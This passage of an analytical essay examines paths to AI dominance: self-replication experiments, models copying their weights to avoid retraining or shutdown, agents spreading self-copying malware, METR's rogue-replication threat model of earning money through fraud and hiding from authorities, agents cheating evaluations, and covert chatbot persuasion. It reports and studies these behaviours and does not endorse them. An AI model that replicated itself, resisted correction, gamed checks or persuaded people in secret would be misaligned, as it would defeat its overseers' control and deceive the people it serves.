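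Most copies didn't include the model. Copies on machines with a suitable processor could run it, but those on smaller devices had to send requests to a machine that was running it. The researchers had also built tools for copying, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself unaided. With those tools, it made a working copy on 88% of the machines it controlled. The small model's ability to replicate therefore depended partly on human programmers.

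The number of copies rose roughly in a straight line at first, not exponentially, and then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. The program took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. Copies that shared a few processors may also have had to wait for one another, though the experiment didn't isolate that effect.

Five days would give an alert defender time to act, but organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to an industry figure cited by Air and colleagues. However, most real networks would be harder to cross than the Toronto one, which had no antivirus or active firewall. Every machine on it had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine. The researchers made no attempt to hide the program, though, so a criminal's version might be harder to catch.

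### Anthropic's warning about household devices

Only a small share of the world's computers have the powerful chips that Palisade's models needed. If AI could replicate on cheap household electronics, it could spread to far more devices. Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) concluded from experiments at Anthropic that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

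The researchers tested the parts of self-copying separately. In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, they bought 15 off-brand television boxes and split a 26-billion-parameter model among them. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, puts the price at about $55 a box, or around $800 in total. The model ran, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 200-token email would take more than eight minutes.

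The third experiment tested the full process on a sealed network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, spread to all eight in four of five trials. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), no other open-weight model in the test completed the process. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

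The experiment left out two of the hardest parts. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reported that the researchers had removed some security steps, which is why they treat the success rate as an upper limit. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server throughout, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The researchers acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

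Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had set them up to succeed. He is right that they showed no self-replication in the sense that Pan and colleagues use, because the model in charge never moved onto the devices. The lack of agency matters less, because the experiments tested capability. The Palisade and Toronto experiments had already shown that models can copy themselves between better computers, but nobody has shown that a model can do it on household devices alone.

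Speed would be a serious obstacle. Suppose a model calls itself 300 times to take over each new device, as the Toronto program might, and writes 500 tokens per call. At 0.39 tokens a second, each device would take about four and a half days. If the model needs 15 devices to run on and takes them over one at a time, a single full copy would take more than two months. Zhou and Freeman expect a household replicator to double in days, so it would have to be far more efficient than this.

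Very small models are also unreliable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls part of the house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model followed the rules, but it also reported switching on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. This is one anecdote about a much smaller model than Anthropic's, but errors like this would be a serious problem in a task with hundreds of steps.

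### Would a model copy itself unasked?

There is less evidence on whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves than on whether they can, and most of the evidence of inclination comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour.

Air and colleagues describe several experiments in which AI systems tried to copy themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model then had an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it took the opportunity in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half the models they tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running and in control of a cluster of computers. Pan and colleagues also saw cases in which a system working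 on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down and copied itself without being told to.

In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model a shared piece of software and conflicting instructions about which programming language to move it to. The agents attacked one another with malware that copied itself, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. They did this to win the dispute, without having been given replication as a goal. But releasing a self-copying program is different from copying one's own weights, and the conflict was artificial, although Anthropic says it had seen similar behaviour in real use.

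The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even though they had become much more capable of doing so. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to copy themselves. They predict that this will change as companies train models for longer tasks, because an agent that survives and controls more resources is more likely to finish. However, companies could train models not to copy themselves.

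A model's tendency to refuse to copy itself is an unreliable safeguard, at least for open-weight models. Users can remove these models' safety training, and in the Palisade tests the Qwen models refused inconsistently even when no one had removed it.

### Income, hardware and evasion

In November 2024, before most of the experiments described here, the evaluation group METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which describes how AI agents might escape human control and replicate into a large population. Air and colleagues credit the analysis with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

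METR supposed that agents would escape human control after somebody stole or published an advanced model's weights. They would need an income, which METR thought they could earn by competing with human criminals. It estimated that 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents might have trouble buying the best chips in bulk, since they couldn't pass as a legitimate company for long, but they could buy ordinary graphics processors in small quantities through front companies. To evade the authorities, they would spread across many small, hidden groups of computers, so that finding one group wouldn't reveal the rest. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

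The income of a population of AI copies sets a rough limit on its size. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for the processor that their smaller models used. At that price, an income of $100 million a year would pay for about 5,700 to 11,400 processors running around the clock. A population of that size could do a lot of damage, but it would have a tiny share of the world's computing power.

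In 2024 this was a chain of plausible guesses. Experiments have since confirmed that models can copy themselves to new machines, but have done much less to confirm the rest. RepliBench tested money-making only with simulated people, and the Palisade and Toronto programs took hardware instead of paying for it. No experiment described here had an AI support a growing population of copies from its own income while people tried to stop it.

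### Agents that leave their weights behind

An agent might also spread without copying its weights. Much of what distinguishes one agent from another is text, such as its instructions, its goals and its record of past actions. An agent could send that text to another computer, where any sufficiently capable model could continue from it. The text might fill a few pages, whereas the larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. A virus spreads in a similar way, since it contains little more than instructions and uses the cell's machinery to carry them out.

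Parts of this already exist. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues demonstrated a piece of text that spread between AI email assistants by getting each assistant to pass it on. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent worked out that the same model was publicly available and had the new machine download it, rather than transferring the weights from its own machine.

Such an agent depends on someone else's model. Pan and colleagues left closed models such as OpenAI's o1 out of their tests because every copy would stop if OpenAI turned off its server. A company could also block the accounts the agent was using. These measures would do little against an agent that used an open-weight model, or one whose instructions worked equally well on several companies' models. But either agent would still need a computer running a capable model.

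### How much intelligence does copying take?

Software has never needed much intelligence to copy itself, and WannaCry, the self-spreading program of 2017, had none. A language model can also deal with an unfamiliar machine on which an older program would fail.

That ability does seem to need some breadth. Pan and colleagues found that success at replication rose with a model's average score on a broad test of reasoning, mathematics, language and other skills (a correlation of 0.69). No model that scored below 39 out of 100 succeeded. Even a small language model has a wide range of skills, and the Qwen model that crossed three continents can also write a poem or summarise a contract. So these experiments show that a system far short of AGI can spread, especially if people build tools to cover its weaknesses, but they don't show that a machine with a single skill could.

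A program that spreads through computers is still far from consuming the Earth's resources, as Critch and Krueger's fast copier would. Its copies use hardware that already exists. Each new copy competes for the processor with other copies and with the machine's owner, who may notice the slowdown. Once the suitable machines are full, the population has reached its carrying capacity and can grow only if people make and power more chips.

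## Would outdoing human science and engineering be enough?

An AI that outdid all human scientists and engineers combined could probably take control of the Earth's resources, or build something that could. By most definitions, though, it would also be generally intelligent or very close to it. An AI that was superior in only one field would be a better example of AI without general intelligence, but what it could do would depend heavily on the field.

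### Two routes from science to dominance

Critch and Krueger set a high standard for technological autonomy. The AI must outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and industry professionals, not just those of a single laboratory. To beat the industry professionals, it must be able to get things built as well as have ideas.

Such an AI could come to dominate by building another system that is prepotent, such as a fast self-copying machine. Critch and Krueger add that it might do this "if so directed by whatever decision process determines its priorities". That process could be the AI's own planning, a company's managers or a government, so the AI itself need not want power.

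The AI could also become prepotent itself if its research and industry expanded faster than people could respond. It might keep needing more energy, land and equipment, and keep inventing ways around any obstacles people created. This route takes far more physical resources than the first, which might need only one well-equipped laboratory.

Both routes assume that better technology brings control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But the few hundred Conquistadors also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, so superior weapons alone might not have been enough to defeat the Aztecs.

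### General intelligence under another name

To outdo the world's scientists and engineers, an AI would have to reason about unfamiliar problems, learn from failed experiments, plan projects that last for years and master fields from chemistry to logistics. Together, those abilities sound like general intelligence. If they are, technological autonomy is one capability an AGI could have, rather than an example of dominance without AGI.

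Under some definitions of AGI, the objection is nearly unanswerable. Mollick counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. That definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, so a technologically autonomous AI would almost certainly qualify. It would probably also have all three properties in Aguirre's definition, because independent research across all of science takes autonomy, generality and intelligence.

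One reply is that the AI could still lack things we expect of a general intelligence, such as social understanding, bodily skill or goals of its own. Only the lack of social understanding does much to support this reply. Many definitions of AGI ignore bodily skill, so an AI without it could still be an AGI. The same is true of goals. An AI that did brilliant research only when asked would be less autonomous, but few people would call it less intelligent.

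A lack of social understanding is a more plausible gap, and current models have a mild version of it. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A much stronger AI of this kind might design excellent reactors but be unable to negotiate with a supplier. It could meet the scientific half of Critch and Krueger's standard, but it would struggle with the industrial half as long as industry involved people.

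The reply therefore helps only a little. A technologically autonomous AI might fall short of AGI, but its abilities would still be very broad, though uneven. The distinction still matters to anyone who waits for AGI before acting, because critics could cite the AI's poor social skills as proof that AGI had not arrived.

### Would superiority in one field do?

AI research is the field most likely to lead to dominance, because an AI that excelled at it could build other AIs with the skills it lacked. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose a danger threshold based on this ability. An AI crosses it if it can improve itself or other AIs until they could cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions. The improvement must take no more than about a year and require at most a handful of people with ordinary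 technical skills.

However, if a narrow research AI built an AGI that took over, humanity would still have lost to general intelligence. The narrow system would only have made it happen sooner. For the takeover to count as dominance without AGI, the system that took over would have to be narrow too.

Biology poses a different danger because its products can copy themselves, so an AI that excelled at it would not need factories to spread what it had designed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention mirror bacteria, which would have reversed molecular structures that might get past the immune defences of living things. They say such bacteria would be extremely hard to create, and leading researchers have called for work on them to stop. Such a disaster would fit the idea of a crucial capability better than that of dominance, since killing people doesn't give the AI control of what they leave behind.

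There is no sign so far of a sudden jump in AI's ability at biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model whose results were mixed compared with earlier models.

A breakthrough in engineering could also matter a great deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of sensors that locate every nuclear submarine, which would weaken a country's ability to retaliate. But a state would still have to build the sensors and act on the data, so the inventor would gain power only if it also controlled the state.

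### Where a computer can check the answer

AI has had its most impressive scientific successes in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI says the model also formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof that another OpenAI model had proposed. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In theoretical physics, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

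Some AI research can now also be partly checked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score from public tests.

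The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the tests they were working on. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no acceptable human idea scored above zero, though the scoring was harsh and gave a method zero if there was even one test it failed to improve.

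The contest favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can produce promising methods in large numbers for people to refine. It can also do so cheaply. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, not counting graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

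More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. That suggests they didn't need expert guidance on these problems, though they still needed people to choose the problems and the tests.

Checking helps because it makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts is:

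1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The AI needs a reliable checker to pick out the right answer from its 300 attempts. Developers can also use a checker in training, to reward the model automatically whenever it gets an answer right.

A checker is only useful if the AI can't fool it. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents submitted the same method repeatedly to get a lucky score, and others secretly used test data. A proof checker is much harder to cheat than a test of whether a model is honest, because mathematicians want the proof itself, while a test score is only indirect evidence of honesty.

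### Where research takes judgment

AI does worse when nobody can score the work automatically. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for other humans. With so few pairs, guessing would often produce a score between 40% and 60%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

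The human researchers weren't very consistent either, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by having them talk through their disagreements and then keeping only the clearest cases. For many proposals, there may be no expert consensus for a model to match.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found a similar weakness when it tested 14 models on choices between ways to continue a project. The models averaged about 51% on research choices, no better than guessing between two options. They scored 58% on one type of engineering question but 36% on another, so research was not always harder than engineering.

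For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025. The proposals covered much the same topics and methods as the papers that human researchers published in 2026, but they rarely contained the same concrete plans. That difference is not necessarily a fault, since original ideas would also differ from what people published. But experts who compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which thought the AI proposals less likely to succeed. They gave their lowest ratings to the ideas that did not appear in any human paper.

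Epoch AI found the same pattern when it tested models on its own staff's work. In October, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. A month later, Hong reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious handicap for a system that must judge its own progress. But Epoch has already handed over one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets it right the first time.

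*TasteVal* (2026) found the opposite for one kind of judgment. Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at designing AI experiments, with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, roughly the benefit of 2.3 times as much computing power. These findings may be compatible. An AI experiment gives a measurable result within hours or days, so a model can learn what a good one looks like. But nobody can yet measure whether a safety proposal will matter in five years. If that explains the difference, AI's judgment may improve first in AI research, the field where superiority would be most dangerous.

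### Experiments, materials and time

Most science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A chemist has to mix the chemicals, and a doctor has to wait to see whether patients recover. Cells grow at their own pace, and a new telescope or chip plant takes years to build. These delays limit how much an AI can speed up research, however fast it runs.

Let *w* be the share of a project's time spent waiting for the physical world, and let *s* be how many times faster the AI makes everything else. The whole project then speeds up by:

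speedup = 1 ÷ [*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*]

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If half of research time is spent waiting for experiments, even an infinitely fast thinker could only double the speed of research. An AI could reduce the waiting by running more experiments at once or by predicting their results well enough to skip some. OpenAI has begun to test whether models can make such predictions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model predicts 21 unpublished results from seven biologists' laboratories, too few to show how many experiments a model could replace. Another test measures how much of a laboratory's work the model can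 do unaided, but the laboratory is simulated, so real problems such as dying cultures and leaking pipettes can't affect the result.

Slow experiments don't prevent an AI from becoming technologically autonomous, because the standard is to outdo human scientists, who also have to wait for their experiments. But the delays would give people more time to notice that they were falling behind, and an AI that needed people's laboratories could lose access to them.

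### From capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI would gain power slowly. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They also think people can decide how much power to give to machines.

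"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a new AI method from the development of products that use it and from people's adoption of those products, and each stage has its own delays. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but at most 3.5% of working hours involved it. These figures are now old, but they show that the number of users can be a misleading measure of how much people use AI in their work.

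Delays are longer where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars also learn from experience, but they took more than two decades because each improvement had to be safe enough to try on a real road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to slow AI in medicine and other risky fields, and they think careless companies will usually lose out. They want people to limit what each system can access, monitor it, and build in automatic stops.

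Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using AI. If that is right, no AI could outdo human science for long, because scientists would use the same AI. But they concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move. They think few real tasks are like this. If science were one of them, scientists could keep up only by following the AI's recommendations, and they would hardly be in control.

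The argument is persuasive about AI that gains power by being useful, because a buyer such as a hospital can refuse it. It is less persuasive about AI that takes over computers without permission, or about governments that fear losing a war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and "unique dynamics", but states would have the strongest reasons to hand power to AI quickly in military settings.

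### When AI builds AI

The delays are shortest inside AI companies. A company that invents a better research agent can use it the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators. Latent Space reported in September 2026 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the ten failures they measured, though avoiding these failures is only part of what makes a model safe.

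Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of about a million researchers. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year. By the formula above, a tenfold speedup is possible only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time. Small AI experiments might meet that condition, but training a leading model takes months and a huge data centre.

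Such progress would keep accelerating if each improvement made the next one easier to find, and would slow down if each made the next one harder. If an AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months and each further doubling takes 20% less time, the first five doublings take about 40 months. If each further doubling takes 20% more time, because the easy ideas have gone, the first five take about 89 months. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, and note that AI development already relies heavily on AI. Clymer and colleagues say that rapid self-improvement is speculative and might never happen.

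Some of the people who work most closely on AI take the possibility seriously. According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come mainly from its use in the world, so even if invention were very fast, the speed of adoption would matter much more. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Governments might not learn about a dangerous ability until long after a company had developed it, which would leave them less time to prepare. And an AI working inside a company already has access to powerful computers. It might use them for unauthorised research, and so could become much more capable before the public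 had adopted anything.

An AI that outdid human science and engineering would still have to use that ability to gain control of mines, power stations and factories. If Binder is right that a fully automated economy would take about a year to double, the physical part of a takeover would last for years even if the AI finished its research in an afternoon. Biology is the main exception, because a self-copying organism could spread much faster.

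## Could persuasion alone lead people to give up control?

An AI that could persuade people to hand over their mines and power stations would not need to build its own. This is the idea behind social acumen, the third capability that might make an AI prepotent. Chatbots can already be more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, but the effect mostly fades within months and is much weaker in everyday use. Changing people's opinions also falls far short of taking control of a country's resources.

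### Hitler's speeches

Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust to show that social acumen could be enough in principle. They describe it as "precipitated in large part by the highly influential natural language outputs" of one person during a time of geopolitical unrest. Language models also produce natural language, so an AI might conceivably do something similar.

Hitler's example shows that words can help cause an enormous catastrophe, but not that words alone are enough. He also had a mass party with its own private army, an economic crisis, and later a state with police and soldiers. With Hitler as their speaker, the Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in the election of May 1928, before the Depression, and 37% in July 1932, when more than five million Germans were out of work. In 2018, the political scientists Peter Selb and Simon Munzert found that Hitler's campaign appearances had a negligible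 effect on the Nazi vote, except in the presidential runoff of 1932. Their method measures local effects, so it could miss the influence of words that spread through newspapers.

Voters never gave Hitler a majority in a free election. The Nazi vote had fallen to 33% by November 1932. Two months later, a few conservative politicians persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler chancellor because they expected to control the new government. The regime then relied heavily on violence to keep power.

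An AI with no party or army would still need people or machines to carry out its instructions, some authority that makes others obey, and a way to deal with those who refuse. It could try to influence people who already have these things. The example is therefore better evidence that persuasion can provide access to existing power than that persuasion can replace that power.

Persuasion could lead to a loss of control in several ways. An AI might persuade people one conversation at a time, or shift the opinion of a whole population. People might become so attached to an AI, or so dependent on it, that they would not let anyone switch it off. Or officials might keep the formal power to decide but stop overruling an AI whose advice has always been good. Most of the experiments study the persuasion of individuals.

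### Conversations that change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a fixed position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

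*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot moved American voters roughly four times as far as the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to a real campaign.

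*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and other personal details.

Two experiments from 2026 were harder tests of AI persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign a real petition with their name and email address.

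| Experiment | People persuaded | Effect soon after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average, compared with no persuasive conversation | 36% to 42% of the effect left after a month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | Over 2,000 in the US presidential experiment | Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris | About a third left after more than a month |
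| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | Odds of greater agreement 81% higher than with a human opponent, if GPT-4 had personal details | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI against experts | 6,923 | 12.9 points, compared with a neutral conversation | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | 12.8 and 19.7 points more people signed, in two studies | A signature is a single act |

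In the contest with experts, AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Many then practised against the AI that had beaten them and still lost. AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. But each person had only £1 to give, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

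In the petition experiments, the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The methods changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. To get a nation's resources by persuasion, an AI would have to convince people who were unwilling and then get them to act on their new opinion, even though they would lose something by doing so.

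### Many claims, some of them false

Chatbots persuade mostly by saying a lot. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were 27% more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence than when just told to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. In the contest with experts, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it only tied with the coached debaters.

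More persuasive models were often less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% when told to use information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The falsehoods don't seem to have helped, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the election experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce dozens of claims runs out of accurate ones.

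In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied to them. A dishonest AI would therefore lose little persuasive power by making false claims, at least until somebody checked them.

The evidence on whether personal details make AI more persuasive is mixed. Without them, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over human debaters in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. But in the much larger *Science* experiments, personalisation never added more than one point, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. The debate result is also imprecise, since the true increase in the odds could plausibly be from 26% to 161%. The results may differ because the debate instructions limited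 GPT-4 to a sentence or two at each stage, so it couldn't win by saying more.

None of this requires the most capable models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. At each turn they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would work best. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, though, so the small model had considerable help. Winning a ten-minute argument is also only part of social acumen. Manipulating a nation would require knowing who holds power, what they want and how they will react over several years, and an AI that knew all this would be closer to general intelligence.

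### From one conversation to a population

An AI can shift mass opinion only if it reaches people:

average shift = share of people reached × average shift among those reached

If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only 5% of the population has one, average opinion moves by half a point.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much AI persuasion matters in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, the chatbot began secretly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

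Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote, the secret persuasion would make a difference of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. One reason the secret persuasion had less effect was that the chatbot had few opportunities to attempt it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

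But low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Users of the secretly persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People resist a persuader they distrust, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026). A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but then more people would notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

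The experiment is a limited guide to what a determined AI could do. The researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions, not its training. A more capable system might be better at choosing when to try to persuade people, and it might have years rather than weeks. Even a shift of one percentage point could decide a close election. But the winner would still be a human government, which voters could later remove.

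### Attachment and dependence

An AI might not need to win arguments if people were fond of it. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Among American adults who use the internet, 27% have significant emotional or social ties to AI, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026).

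These figures show that AI has many chances to influence people, but not how strongly it influences them. In most countries, young people most often gave their AI companion a medium rating. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so they had someone else to consult before doing what a chatbot suggests. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't establish whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.

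Users' attachment to an AI seems more likely to protect it than to give it new resources. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a friend. The company restored it for paying users within days. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew the model again, despite more protests. So users' attachment can delay a shutdown, but in this case it didn't prevent one. A delay could matter more if the model were dangerous and spreading, and if some of the people responsible for stopping it were attached to it.

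Dependence could have the same effect without affection. A person who relies on an AI to manage money, medicine or work may oppose switching it off for purely practical reasons, even if the AI has said nothing persuasive.

### Advice that nobody overrules

Sotala describes an AI that is officially confined to advising a company but in practice controls it, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, a large technology company takes increasingly questionable actions on its AI's advice, until the company is too powerful for society to stop.

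It can be perfectly reasonable to defer to such a system. Suppose an official makes the wrong choice on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the AI on 1%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the official is right is:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

An official who overruled the AI would therefore be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. Deferring to the AI also makes it easier to avoid blame. If the AI's advice fails, an official who followed it can point to the AI's excellent record, but an official who ignored the advice and turned out to be wrong has no such excuse.

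However, that record comes mostly from routine questions. An AI could be right thousands of times and still give bad advice on the one decision that would hand it, or its owner, lasting control. This could happen without the AI planning it, if it pursued the wrong target like the program in Wiener's bottle factory. Officials who had stopped checking its advice would find out late.

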